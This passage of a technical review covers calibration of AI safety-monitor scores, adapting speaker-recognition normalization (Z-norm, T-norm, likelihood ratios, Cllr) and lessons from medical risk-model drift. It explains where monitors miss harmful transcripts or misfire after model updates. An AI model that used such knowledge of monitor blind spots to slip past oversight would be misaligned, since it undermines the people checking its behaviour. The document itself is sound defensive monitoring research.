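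Normalization is harder still when the cohort doesn't cover the test conditions at all. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) took 1,000 cohort recordings from each domain in its training data. S-norm and adaptive S-norm worked well on test data that resembled the training data. On unseen conditions, both failed on a measure that penalizes poor calibration as well as poor ranking.

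Shire and Kim encountered a mismatched cohort when repairing a real monitor. Their probe rescaled its inputs using means and standard deviations from the training prompts, half of which were harmful. After a model update, they re-estimated these statistics on the new model. When they used a half-harmful set again, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. With traffic that was 99% benign, it was 5 to 24 times the target, usually worse than with no repair. This is probably because the average benign prompt used to fall well on the safe side of the mean, and centring on benign prompts moves it to the middle. A benign cohort suits the probe's final scores, where the aim is to hold the benign false-positive rate steady, but not inputs that were originally centred on a mix of benign and harmful prompts.

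### Heavy tails and outliers

A mean and a standard deviation describe the bulk of a distribution, but a monitor's threshold lies in the upper tail. Mirghafori and Heck found that slightly more impostor scores fell in that tail than a normal curve predicts. When they set thresholds from the normal curve, a 1% target gave 1.18% false positives and a 5% target gave 5.50%. When they used the actual distribution of another set of impostor scores, the rates were 0.94% and 5.21%. *Privacy-Preserving Speaker Recognition with Cohort Score Normalisation* (2019) says that cohort scores seldom follow a normal distribution, which is one reason for using adaptive versions of the normalization. Shire and Kim also found that, in eight of the nine first-phase cells, the 99th percentile of a monitor's benign scores was higher than a normal curve predicts.

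The error grows as the target false positive rate gets lower. Suppose 95% of a model's benign scores follow N(0,1), but the remaining 5% come from an unusual kind of task and spread three times as widely. The overall standard deviation is 1.18. A normalized threshold of 2.326, which should give 1% false positives, gives 1.2%, close enough for most purposes. A threshold of 3.09, which should give 0.1%, gives 0.57%, nearly six times the target. Counting how many cohort scores lie above the threshold avoids the problem if the cohort is large enough to include scores that far out.

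Outliers in the cohort cause the opposite error. If 99 of an operator's 100 cohort scores follow N(0,1) and the other is a 10 from an attack mislabelled as benign, the mean rises to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 1.41. The normalized threshold of 2.326 then corresponds to a raw score of 3.37, and the detection rate falls from 75% to 35%. Matějka and colleagues guard against this by discarding cohort scores more than four or five standard deviations from the mean.

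Engineers who combine several biometric measurements, such as a face, a fingerprint and the shape of a hand, have other remedies. One is to replace the mean by the median and the standard deviation by the MAD, the median distance from the median:

s′ = (s − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when scores follow a normal curve. In the example with the mislabelled attack, using the MAD keeps the raw threshold at 2.37 and detection at 74%. But the MAD is as insensitive to genuine tails as it is to mistakes, so in the example with the unusual tasks it gives 1.8% false positives at the 1% target, compared with 1.2% for the standard deviation.

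The tanh method squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1:

s′ = ½ [tanh(0.01 (s − μ) / σ) + 1].

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the genuine users' scores, estimated so that extreme values have little weight. In a comparison on 100 users, min–max scaling, z-scores and tanh all worked well when applied before adding the scores from the three body parts, but only tanh was also insensitive to outliers. For a monitor with a single score, squeezing the scores with tanh makes no difference, because it preserves their order and the threshold can be moved to match. A monitor's counterpart to genuine users is harmful transcripts, which are scarce, so an operator would probably have to estimate μ and σ from benign ones instead.

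Ordinary normalization reduces a cohort's scores to two numbers, which loses information. *Decision Making Based on Cohort Scores for Speaker Verification* (2016) compared it with a small neural network whose inputs included a recording's scores against all ten cohort models. The equal error rate was 1.62% with raw scores, 1.64% with normalization and 1.08% with the best network. The test had only 1,220 true-speaker trials, so the improvement amounts to about seven fewer misses, and three of the six networks that used other combinations of the same inputs did worse than the raw scores.

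Heo and colleagues also turned to patterns after their enrolled cohort failed. They lower a segment's score if its scores vary widely across all the enrolled speakers, or if the pattern of those scores differs from the one the claimed speaker's own recordings produced. This raised accuracy from 81.6% to 85.3% on the meetings and from 87.9% to 91.1% on the synthetic benchmark, without an external cohort. It made results slightly worse with only ten enrolled speakers, so it might do the same in a fleet of ten models.

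As Li and Lee point out, normalized scores are still not likelihood ratios. Converting them takes a separate calibration step. In *Impostor score statistics as quality measures*, Cumani and Sarni (2022) feed the cohort statistics into that step as extra inputs instead of normalizing scores with them.

### From speakers to monitored models

In the monitoring version of this method, the monitored model corresponds to the enrolled speaker, the task to the test recording, and benign transcripts to impostor comparisons. A monitor's score for model m on task k then has two possible corrections.

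Z-norm uses the model's own known-benign transcripts, from many tasks, as the cohort:

Z(m, k) = (s(m, k) − μ_m) / σ_m.

Cohort normalization corrects for a model whose harmless output tends to get high scores, perhaps because the monitor treats its writing style as suspicious. Such a model is the counterpart of a "lamb" in speaker recognition, a speaker who is easy to imitate.

T-norm uses other models' transcripts on the same task:

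T(m, k) = (s(m, k) − μ_k) / σ_k.

T-norm corrects for tasks that look alarming whichever model does them, as OR-Bench prompts did to WildGuard. These tasks are like the "wolves" in speaker recognition, whose voices tend to score high against other speakers' models. Suppose a monitor rates one transcript 8 out of 10 on a task where other models average 6, and another transcript 5 on a task where they average 2. If the standard deviation is 1 on both tasks, T-norm turns the 8 into 2 and the 5 into 3, so the transcript with the lower rating is the more unusual one.

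Both cohorts contain only benign transcripts, so neither correction helps with a model whose harmful transcripts get low scores, the counterpart of a goat in speaker recognition. An operator can find such a model only by scoring harmful transcripts from it.

Some direct evidence, all from activation probes, supports the Z-norm half of this mapping. Shire and Kim's two-moment model, described earlier, shows that a shift and a stretch of the benign scores account for most of the change in false positives after an update. Their repairs include a z-score transfer, which is similar to Z-norm, but their main results are for a simpler method that resets the threshold using a stored set of benign prompts. This method brought the false-positive rate back to its target in all nine first-phase cells. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used a similar method after fine-tuning models on a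 few examples. With thresholds set on 100 benign prompts for a 5% target, false-positive rates on other benign prompts ranged from 4% to 9%, a spread that could be largely due to chance in samples this small.

Shire and Kim also cite a concurrent study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. After an update, the study re-centred the scores on unlabelled inputs, which works if the update shifts all the scores by the same amount. But it also proved that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can give well-calibrated probabilities after every update.

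All these tests ran the same prompts through the model before and after a change. Applying Z-norm to a fleet of unrelated models, each writing its own transcripts for a text monitor to score, is an extrapolation from these tests. Using T-norm across models, and therefore ZT-norm and S-norm, is so far only an analogy to speaker recognition.

The analogy is probably imperfect. Two recordings of different people are an impostor comparison by definition, so speaker recognition gets its cohort labels with almost no effort, whereas in safety monitoring somebody has to establish that a transcript is benign. T-norm also assumes that the other models behaved well on the task. If they all misbehaved, the correction would hide a real risk.

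In speaker recognition, T-norm compares one fixed recording with many speaker models. Each AI model instead produces a new transcript, so the spread σ_k includes real differences in what the models did. The method is closest to the original when probes on several models score the same prompt. It fails for a text monitor that reads only the prompt, because every model gets the same score and σ_k is zero. Ratings from 1 to 10 can also make σ_k zero on easy tasks, where every transcript may get a 1, so an operator would need to set a minimum value for σ_k.

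Adaptive selection carries over least well. A speaker verification score measures similarity, so the highest-scoring cohort members resemble the speaker, and the method selects the right language without needing language labels. A monitor's score measures risk, and two transcripts with high scores may have nothing else in common. A model's 200 highest-scoring benign transcripts would show the upper tail of its benign scores, which is useful for setting a strict threshold, but selecting them would not match transcripts by task. The operator would have to do that by other means, such as task labels.

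Z-norm is also easier to run than T-norm. For a new model, it takes one pass over a stored set of benign tasks. T-norm with 20 other models would mean running each live task 20 more times, and those runs might send emails or change files. T-norm is therefore practical mainly for recurring types of task, for which the operator can collect the other models' transcripts in advance.

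## Turning scores into likelihood ratios

A normalized score still doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. In the first section's example, a score of 2.326 marked the top 1% of benign cases on two models, but its likelihood ratio was 12 on one and 3.7 on the other.

Speaker recognition and forensic voice comparison express scores as log-likelihood ratios instead:

ℓ(s) = log [P(s | harmful) / P(s | benign)],

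with natural logarithms. A value of 0 favours neither side, 2.30 means that the score is ten times as probable for a harmful case, and −2.30 means that it is ten times as probable for a benign one. In forensic work, this lets an expert report the strength of the voice evidence without judging how likely the suspect was to be the speaker in the first place, which is a question for the court.

### The Bayes threshold

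Once scores are log-likelihood ratios, the best threshold follows from the base rate and the costs of the two errors. Brümmer and de Villiers (2013), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, a guide to calibration software for speaker recognition, give the derivation. Let p be the base rate, C_miss the cost of missing a harmful case and C_fa the cost of a false alarm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Staying silent on a case with score s costs P(harmful | s) · C_miss on average, and raising an alarm costs P(benign | s) · C_fa. The alarm is the cheaper choice, or equally cheap, when

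P(harmful | s) · C_miss ≥ P(benign | s) · C_fa.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm are the likelihood ratio times p / (1 − p). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives the rule "raise an alarm if ℓ(s) ≥ η", where

η = log [(1 − p) · C_fa / (p · C_miss)].

Suppose a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.001, η = log(0.999 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30. At a base rate of 0.02, η = log(0.98 / 2) ≈ −0.71. For the first section's monitor, with benign scores following N(0,1) and harmful ones N(3,1), the log-likelihood ratio is 3s − 4.5, so these thresholds correspond to the following raw scores and error rates:

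| Base rate | Bayes threshold | Raw score | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.30 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.02 | −0.71 | 1.26 | 10.3% | 96% |

Because the threshold is negative, an alarm is worthwhile even when the score is twice as likely to come from a benign case as from a harmful one. In both rows, the alarm goes off when the probability of harm reaches 1 in 101. An operator who can't review a tenth of the benign traffic has given false alarms too little weight.

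The formula for η has no term for the monitor or the monitored model. Different monitors in a fleet, such as a probe on one model and a text classifier on another, could therefore use the same threshold if the base rate and costs were the same and every score were a correct log-likelihood ratio, but correct ratios are difficult to get.

### Fitting the conversion

The usual method is logistic regression with a scale and an offset:

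ℓ = a·s + b.

For the example monitor, a is 3 and b is −4.5. After the update that turned each score s into 0.5 + 1.2s, the correct values are a = 2.5 and b = −5.75. The new scale and offset fully correct for the update, as they would for any update that shifted and stretched harmful and benign scores in the same way.

To find a and b, engineers need scores from cases known to be harmful and cases known to be benign. Lavrentyeva, Novoselov and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Different Calibration Methods for Deep Speaker Embedding based Verification Systems*, give the standard quantity to minimize:

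π · (average over harmful cases of log(1 + e^−(ℓ + k))) + (1 − π) · (average over benign cases of log(1 + e^(ℓ + k))),

where k = log(π / (1 − π)). The formula averages the two classes separately, so the share of harmful cases in the training set doesn't affect the balance between them. The engineer chooses π to make the fit most accurate near the base rate that matters.

Ordinary logistic regression software lacks this weighting, so the log odds of harm it returns depend on the ratio of harmful to benign examples in the training set. With 100 harmful and 900 benign examples, that ratio multiplies the odds by 1/9. The engineer must add log 9, or about 2.20, to remove this factor and get a log-likelihood ratio.

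Isotonic regression drops the straight line and assumes only that a higher score is never weaker evidence of harm. The standard algorithm for fitting it is pool-adjacent-violators. Suppose six cases, sorted from the lowest score to the highest, are benign, benign, harmful, benign, harmful and harmful. The algorithm starts by assigning 0 to each benign case and 1 to each harmful one, which gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third value is higher than the fourth, which violates the assumption, so the algorithm pools those two cases and gives each the average, 0.5. The values are now 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which never decrease, and they are the estimated probabilities of harm. Because the sample has equally many harmful and benign cases, the odds of harm equal the likelihood ratio, which is 0 for the two lowest scores, 1 for the middle two and infinite for the top two.

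The infinite ratio shows the weakness of isotonic regression on small samples. Isotonic regression is optimal on the data used to fit it, by any sensible measure of calibration, but Brümmer and de Villiers found that logistic regression usually does better on new data. Logistic regression works best when scores are roughly normal, while isotonic regression gives the same answer after any increasing transformation of the scores.

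Isotonic regression suits monitors that rate runs from 1 to 10, since it needs only a count at each rating. If 5% of harmful runs and 0.1% of benign runs get a 7, the likelihood ratio for a 7 is 50 and its natural logarithm is 3.9. But if no benign run in the sample got a 10, the ratio for a 10 is infinite, and the operator has to pool the 10s with the 9s or cap the ratio.

Neither method can represent every pair of distributions. In one of Brümmer and de Villiers's synthetic examples, non-target scores follow N(0,1) and target scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The true log-likelihood ratio falls as the score drops to −1 and then rises again, because the wider distribution has the higher density at both extremes. The same would happen with a monitor whose harmful scores are more spread out than its benign ones, and a straight line with a positive slope would understate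 the evidence of harm in very low scores.

### Measuring the calibration loss

Brümmer and du Preez (2006), in *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection*, proposed the standard measure of how good a set of log-likelihood ratios is. It is called Cllr:

Cllr = ½ [average over harmful cases of log₂(1 + e^−ℓ) + average over benign cases of log₂(1 + e^ℓ)].

A monitor that reports ℓ = 0 for every case gets a Cllr of 1, and a perfect one gets 0. Confident errors raise Cllr sharply. A benign case contributes 3.5 to the average for benign cases if its ℓ is 2.30, and 14.4 if its ℓ is 10. Brümmer and du Preez show that Cllr is equivalent to an expected loss over a range of applications with different base rates and error penalties, so it doesn't depend on any one threshold.

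Brümmer and du Preez also split Cllr into two parts. The first, the minimum Cllr, is the Cllr after the best recalibration that keeps the scores in order. Evaluators compute it by running pool-adjacent-violators on the test scores with their true labels. It reflects how well the scores separate the two classes. The second part, the calibration loss, is the difference between Cllr and this minimum.

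Detection cost has the same pair of values at a single operating point. In its normalized form, it is

C(θ) = P_miss(θ) + β · P_fa(θ), with β = (1 − p) · C_fa / (p · C_miss),

where P_miss and P_fa are the miss rate and false-positive rate at threshold θ. The actual cost uses the Bayes threshold, log β. The minimum cost uses whichever threshold turns out best on the labelled test data. When β is at least 1, a cost of 1 is what an operator would incur by never raising an alarm, so a monitor with an actual cost above 1 is worse than none.

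The worked example shows what these measures detect. Suppose the operator keeps the old conversion, 3s − 4.5, after the update. These are the results for a base rate of 0.001 and misses 100 times as costly as false alarms:

| Measure | Before the update | After the update, old conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Cllr | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Minimum Cllr | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Actual detection cost | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Minimum detection cost | 0.35 | 0.35 |

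The two minimum values, like AUROC, don't change. The actual detection cost more than doubles because false positives rise from 1.2% to 7.0%, which outweighs the fall in misses from 23% to 6%.

Cllr also has an advantage over expected calibration error, which compares stated confidence with accuracy. A monitor that gives every input the same probability can't separate harmful inputs from benign ones, and its Cllr can't be better than 1, but its expected calibration error can still be low. In the vision-language study by Weng and colleagues, giving every input a probability of 0.403 produced a lower average calibration error on both benchmarks than the mean of 15 prompts did.

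### Preset thresholds in the NIST evaluations

NIST's speaker recognition evaluations, which began in 1996, show how a field can make calibration part of the test. For many years, each team submitted a score and a yes-or-no decision for every trial, and NIST computed the main result from the decisions. Teams could therefore do well by tuning one threshold for one operating point.

That approach caused problems in 2010, when NIST changed the base rate and costs. The Bayes threshold rose from about 2.3 to 6.9, so accepting a speaker required a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 instead of 10. According to Brümmer and de Villiers, participants at first didn't know how to calibrate their systems for the new threshold, and NIST had underestimated how many trials the test needed.

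In 2006, NIST invited teams to submit likelihood ratios, reasoning that such scores can serve any application. In 2012 it required them and dropped the yes-or-no decisions, as *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) describes. NIST now applies the thresholds itself. Its 2024 evaluation plan (NIST, 2024) sets equal costs for the two errors and base rates of 0.01 and 0.005, which give thresholds of log 99 ≈ 4.60 and log 199 ≈ 5.29. The main result is the average actual cost at the two thresholds. With a single threshold, a team could hide a wrong scale by choosing a suitable offset, but this is harder with two.

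NIST also divides the audio trials into eight groups by the speaker's gender and whether the two recordings match in language and source. It applies the same thresholds in every group and averages the costs. This penalizes a system whose scores are higher on phone calls than on video, even if it ranks the trials well within each group. A fleet operator could copy the design by publishing the thresholds in advance and treating each monitored model as a group.

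The previous evaluation showed that good calibration across conditions is possible but not automatic. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the best audio systems were well calibrated, even though many trials compared different languages or a phone call with a video. Systems that combined voices with faces distinguished people better but had high calibration errors, mainly because of the face recognition component. All the teams had a labelled development set that mirrored the test conditions, which the operator of a newly released model may lack.

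### Conversions that depend on the condition

Using one scale and offset for all cases will be wrong if scores are distributed differently in long and short recordings, or in clean and noisy ones. The same problem can occur with transcripts. If a monitor reports the highest score it finds in a transcript, long benign transcripts give it more chances to find a high one. Suppose benign scores follow N(1,1) in long transcripts and N(0,1) in short ones, while harmful scores follow N(3,1) at either length. The correct natural log-likelihood ratio for a score s is then 3s − 4.5 in short transcripts and 2s − 4 in long ones, so a score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of 90 in a short transcript and 7.4 in a long one.

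Speaker recognition engineers have several ways to pass such information to the conversion. They can fit a separate scale and offset for each condition. They can add measures of quality to the logistic regression, as Li and Lee do:

ℓ = a·s + w·q + b,

where q is a list of measures such as the recordings' durations and average cohort scores, and w holds their weights. This changes only the offset, so it could not reproduce the example above, in which the scale changes too. A neural network can instead predict both the scale and the offset for each trial. In a method called trial-based calibration, the software selects training data that resemble the trial in question and fits a new conversion for that trial alone.

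Only some of these methods need labels for the conditions. The system in *A Speaker Verification Backend for Improved Calibration Performance across Varying Conditions* (Ferrer and McLaren, 2020) learns to describe each recording's condition while it learns to verify speakers, so nobody has to label recordings as noisy or clean.

For a monitor, the corresponding inputs would be the monitored model, the task and the transcript's length. Using model identity as an input can introduce bias. Suppose the training set for model A has 100 harmful and 900 benign transcripts, and the set for model B has 10 harmful and 990 benign ones. Ordinary logistic regression would give A's transcripts an offset 2.4 higher than B's, even if the monitor scored both models identically, because the operator happened to collect more harmful examples for A. Giving the harmful and benign examples equal total weight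 within each model prevents this. A new release also has no offset until the operator has labelled some of its transcripts, whereas length and benign cohort statistics are available immediately.

Evidence from the 2024 NIST evaluation favours condition-dependent conversion over normalization. *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) fitted a separate scale and offset for each pairing of phone and video recordings. For the best type of classifier, trained only on the data NIST allowed, this lowered the minimum detection cost from 0.606 to 0.572. Adaptive S-norm raised it to 0.720, even though the team had chosen its cohort size to suit the test data. The separate conversions could lower the minimum cost because they put scores from the different pairings on a common scale, and that cost is calculated with one threshold for all trials.

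However, the conversions came from the 2021 data, and the 2024 recordings were in different languages. The conversions reduced the differences between groups but didn't make the scores correct overall, so Cumani and colleagues had to add a second conversion, fitted on development data that matched the test. Using duration as an input helped little, perhaps because earlier stages of the system had already compensated for it.

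An elaborate conversion can perform much worse than a simple one under conditions missing from the training data. Lavrentyeva and colleagues compared logistic regression with a neural network that predicts a scale and an offset for each trial. They made the final adjustment to every system on the same set of 2018 phone calls, then measured the actual detection cost on one matching test set and three mismatched ones.

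| Conversion | Matching calls | New language | New channel | New language and channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.185 | 0.577 | 0.540 | 0.975 |
| Logistic regression with adaptive S-norm | 0.195 | 0.257 | 0.245 | 0.737 |
| Network | 0.168 | 2.042 | 0.261 | 0.746 |
| Network with duration and adaptive S-norm | 0.167 | 0.883 | 0.236 | 0.713 |

The network did best on matching calls and halved the cost on the new channel. On the new language its cost was 2.042, twice the cost of rejecting every caller. Its minimum cost there was 0.399, so it could still rank the trials, and most of the cost came from converting scores to likelihood ratios. Lavrentyeva and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to recognise speakers as well as acoustic conditions, because doing so also reduced its training loss. When they penalised this and added S-norm, the cost fell to 0.257,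 the same as for logistic regression with S-norm.

Normalization fixed the conversion in this study but made it worse in Cumani and colleagues' study, so it is still unclear whether to normalize. The two studies used different cohorts, and Cumani and colleagues attribute their poor results partly to the lack of a large cohort that matched the test.

*A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* reports more success on unseen data. Its conversion uses the recordings' durations and an automatic description of their condition. Training on many different datasets at once consistently improved calibration on held-out datasets, including some that differed markedly from the training data. But this worked only when the scoring stage was trained together with the conversion rather than kept fixed. The owner of an activation probe could train both together, but an operator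 who buys access to a guard model usually can't retrain it.

Weng and colleagues' safety classifiers show a similar trade-off between fit and robustness. Using labels from one image benchmark, the researchers chose the best combination of a prompt and a conversion, and separately fitted a conversion to the average of 15 prompts. The figures are log losses averaged over seven models, where lower is better.

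| Score | Same benchmark | Other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 prompts, no conversion | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| One prompt with its conversion | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Average of 15 prompts with its conversion | 0.566 | 0.651 |

The single prompt did better than the average for all seven models on the benchmark that supplied the labels, but worse for six of the seven on the other benchmark. Always predicting a probability of 0.5 gives a log loss of 0.693, so the single prompt's probabilities were barely better than that on the second benchmark. Unsafe inputs made up 40% of the first benchmark's training data and 43% of the second benchmark, so a different base rate can't explain much of the decline.

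### The shortage of harmful examples

The main objection to likelihood ratios for monitoring is that they require scores from representative harmful cases, which operators rarely have. The equivalent scores in speaker recognition are easy to collect, since any two recordings of the same person form a true-speaker trial. The development set for the 2021 evaluation covered only 20 people but contained 14,458 such trials. The training data in *A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (2014) had about 42 million scores, of which roughly 29,000 (0.07%) came from true-speaker trials.

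Brümmer and de Villiers use the rule of thumb that a calibration or test dataset should be large enough for the system to make at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at every operating point of interest. At a threshold of 2.30, the example monitor misses 23% of harmful cases, so the dataset needs about 130 harmful cases to produce 30 misses. At −0.71 the monitor misses 4%, so the dataset needs about 730. The rule assumes independent trials, so 130 variations on one attack would count as far fewer than 130 trials.

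Collecting these cases from live traffic is slow. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, reviewers would have to label about 130,000 randomly chosen cases to find 130 harmful ones. Reviewing only alarms is quicker but biases the sample. If the operator learns only of harmful cases that score above 2.326, those cases average 3.42, while all harmful cases average 3, so the monitor seems to separate harmful from benign cases better than it does.

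One option is to plant test cases, either by having red-teamers write attacks or by instructing a model to misbehave. The operator can produce as many examples as the budget allows, but they may be easier to detect than real ones. Suppose the scores of planted cases follow N(4,1) and those of real cases follow N(3,1). A conversion fitted on the planted cases puts the threshold of 2.30 at a raw score of 2.58. The monitor then detects 92% of the planted cases but only 66% of the real ones, whereas with the correct conversion it would detect 77% of the real ones. Such an error is plausible given the earlier finding that monitors mostly catch the blunt requests that models already refuse.

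Another option is to pool harmful examples from many monitored models. The operator could normalize each model's scores with its own benign cohort and then fit one conversion to all of them, so that a model with only five harmful examples can also use evidence from the others. This assumes that harmful scores lie about equally far above the benign average on every model, which may not hold. In Swart and Brümmer's speaker recognition data, true-speaker scores varied from person to person much more than impostor scores did. If harmful scores vary as much between models, a pooled conversion will be right on average but wrong for many individual models. A possible compromise is Cumani and colleagues' two-step approach, which fits a first conversion to plentiful older data and a second to a smaller set that matches current conditions.

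The remaining option is to work with few examples and report wide uncertainty. Suppose the operator of the example monitor has ten harmful cases with an average score of 3 and already knows that harmful scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% interval for the true mean of harmful scores runs from 2.38 to 3.62, which puts the likelihood ratio of a score of 2.27 between about 5 and 13. That range would be precise enough for many decisions, but it accounts only for random sampling error. If the ten cases are unrepresentative, the true ratio can lie well outside it.

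Sometimes it is better not to report a likelihood ratio. *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition* extends trial-based calibration so that the system rejects a trial when it can't find enough matching data to fit a conversion. This and other changes brought the calibration loss close to zero on the test data. A monitor could likewise withhold the ratio for a new model or an unfamiliar task and report only the score's rank among benign cases, which can be computed without harmful examples.

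## Calibration drift in medical risk prediction

For decades, hospitals have used models that estimate a patient's probability of death or illness from age, diagnoses and test results. Hospitals usually find out what happened to the patient, so they can check whether those probabilities stay accurate. Typically, a model keeps ranking patients about as well as before while its probabilities move away from the observed rates.

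### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, only 2.8% died, but the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%. The predicted risk had gone from 1.4 times the actual death rate to 2.7 times. EuroSCORE's AUROC, which medical papers call the c-statistic, varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

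Predicted risk rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, both of which raise the score. Deaths probably fell because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, and EuroSCORE has no input for the quality of care. If better care cuts everyone's odds of dying by about the same factor, the frailest patients are still the most likely to die, so the score ranks patients about as well as before and its AUROC changes little.

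A successor, EuroSCORE II, came out in 2012, about 13 years after the original, and also overestimated deaths. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) found that observed deaths in Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019 ranged from 50% to 95% of the predicted number, depending on the quarter.

Models predicting kidney injury at US veterans' hospitals drifted in the same direction. Van Calster and colleagues summarise work by Davis and colleagues, who developed the models on admissions from 2003 and followed them until 2012. AUROC stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares seven methods on veterans' data and reports that calibration deteriorated in all of them, but less in random forests and neural networks than in regressions.

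Using ranks instead of probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. The Veterans Health Administration has a score for the risk that a patient will go to hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) calculated it for more than 5 million veterans a year and flagged the tenth with the highest scores. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of flags that were correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The score caught about 48% of events in both years, but the event rate had dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%. When fewer patients fall ill, a cut-off that always flags a tenth of them has to flag more healthy ones. Similarly, a safety monitor that always flags the same share of traffic would flag more harmless traffic when harmful traffic becomes rarer.

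Ranking holds up less well when a risk model is used in a new place. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in their development data to 0.64 in other data. About a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more like one another and so harder to rank. Applying a monitor to an unrelated new AI model may be more like moving a risk model to a new hospital than like using it for another year at the same one.

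### Intercept and slope

Statisticians describe miscalibration with two numbers, the calibration intercept a and the calibration slope b:

logit p′ = a + b · logit p,

where p is the predicted risk, p′ is the corrected risk, and logit p = log(p / (1 − p)) is the natural logarithm of the odds. This is the straight line of logistic calibration from the previous section, applied to a probability instead of a raw score, except that a is now the offset and b the scale. To estimate them, an analyst fits a logistic regression of the observed outcomes on logit p.

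A model with a = 0 and b = 1 needs no correction. If b is 1 and a is negative, the model overestimates everyone's risk. If b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts nearly 100% for a group in which 75% have the outcome, and nearly 0% for a group in which 25% do. If b is above 1, the predictions are not extreme enough. When b differs from 1, a is the correction for a patient with a predicted risk of 50% and no longer measures the overall level. Analysts therefore often fix b at 1 to check whether predictions are too high or too low on average.

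Both numbers can vary widely between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average slope was 0.50. For a new hospital, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

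### The repair ladder

The smallest repair changes only the intercept, a single number. The next changes the intercept and the slope. The largest refits the whole model, which gives every input a new weight and may add new inputs. Each larger repair can correct more kinds of error but needs more data.

Two hospitals in China show what an intercept shift does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, studied children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that can cause aneurysms in the arteries of the heart. Medium-sized or giant aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of the children at one hospital and 9.7% at the other. Suppose a model is well calibrated at the first hospital. The intercept shift for the second is

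a = logit 0.097 − logit 0.024 = −2.23 + 3.71 ≈ 1.47,

which multiplies everyone's odds by e^1.47, or about 4.4. A predicted risk of 10% has odds of 0.111. Multiplying gives 0.485, which is a risk of about 33%. A risk of 2% becomes 8%, and a risk of 50% becomes 81%.

This calculation assumes that aneurysms are more common at the second hospital, but that the model's predictions for children with aneurysms have the same distribution at both hospitals, as do its predictions for children without them. The likelihood ratio for each prediction is then unchanged, and only the base rate in Bayes' rule differs. If the second hospital instead has more aneurysms because its patients arrive with worse test results, the model already predicts higher risks for them, and the shift would count the same difference twice.

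Zhang and colleagues trained their model on data in which they had raised the share of aneurysms to 49%, so its uncorrected risk estimates were far too high at both hospitals. Lowering the intercept corrected the average risk at the second hospital, but the calibration slope stayed near 0.7 and the model still overestimated risks above 20%.

An intercept shift can also be the wrong repair even when event rates match. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, predicted which thyroid cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine. This happened to 15.1% of the patients used for training and 14.8% of those at another hospital. At the second hospital, AUROC was 0.892 but the calibration slope was 0.304. The average prediction in the high-risk group was 68%, but the observed rate was 37%. In the middle group,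 the average prediction was 0.3%, but 2 of 13 patients had the outcome. Lowering every risk would improve predictions for the high-risk group and worsen them for the middle group, so this model needs a new slope. These figures are rough because the second hospital had only 18 events.

According to *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, refitting is seldom the first choice. The new dataset is often small, so the refitted model may overfit, and refitting discards the old data. A short time window captures recent changes but may contain too few patients, while a long one includes patients from before the change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* tested every step of the ladder on COVID-19 patients and settled on a window of the latest 2,000 patients.

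Even small updates can harm a model that is already well calibrated. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updating a model while the event rate was constant made its calibration worse than not updating it, presumably because each update fitted random variation. When the event rate changed, the calibration intercept of the model without updates moved steadily away from zero, while all the calibration slopes stayed within 0.02 of 1.

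One way to choose a repair is a closed test, which keeps the smallest one that fits the new data about as well as a full refit. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* that this test sometimes picks the full refit even in small samples. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared strategies on real patients and favoured frequent recalibration, which also depended least on window length.

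### Drift in level and drift in structure

Shifting the intercept is enough to recalibrate the model if only the level of risk has drifted. If the inputs now relate to the outcome differently, some of the model's weights are wrong.

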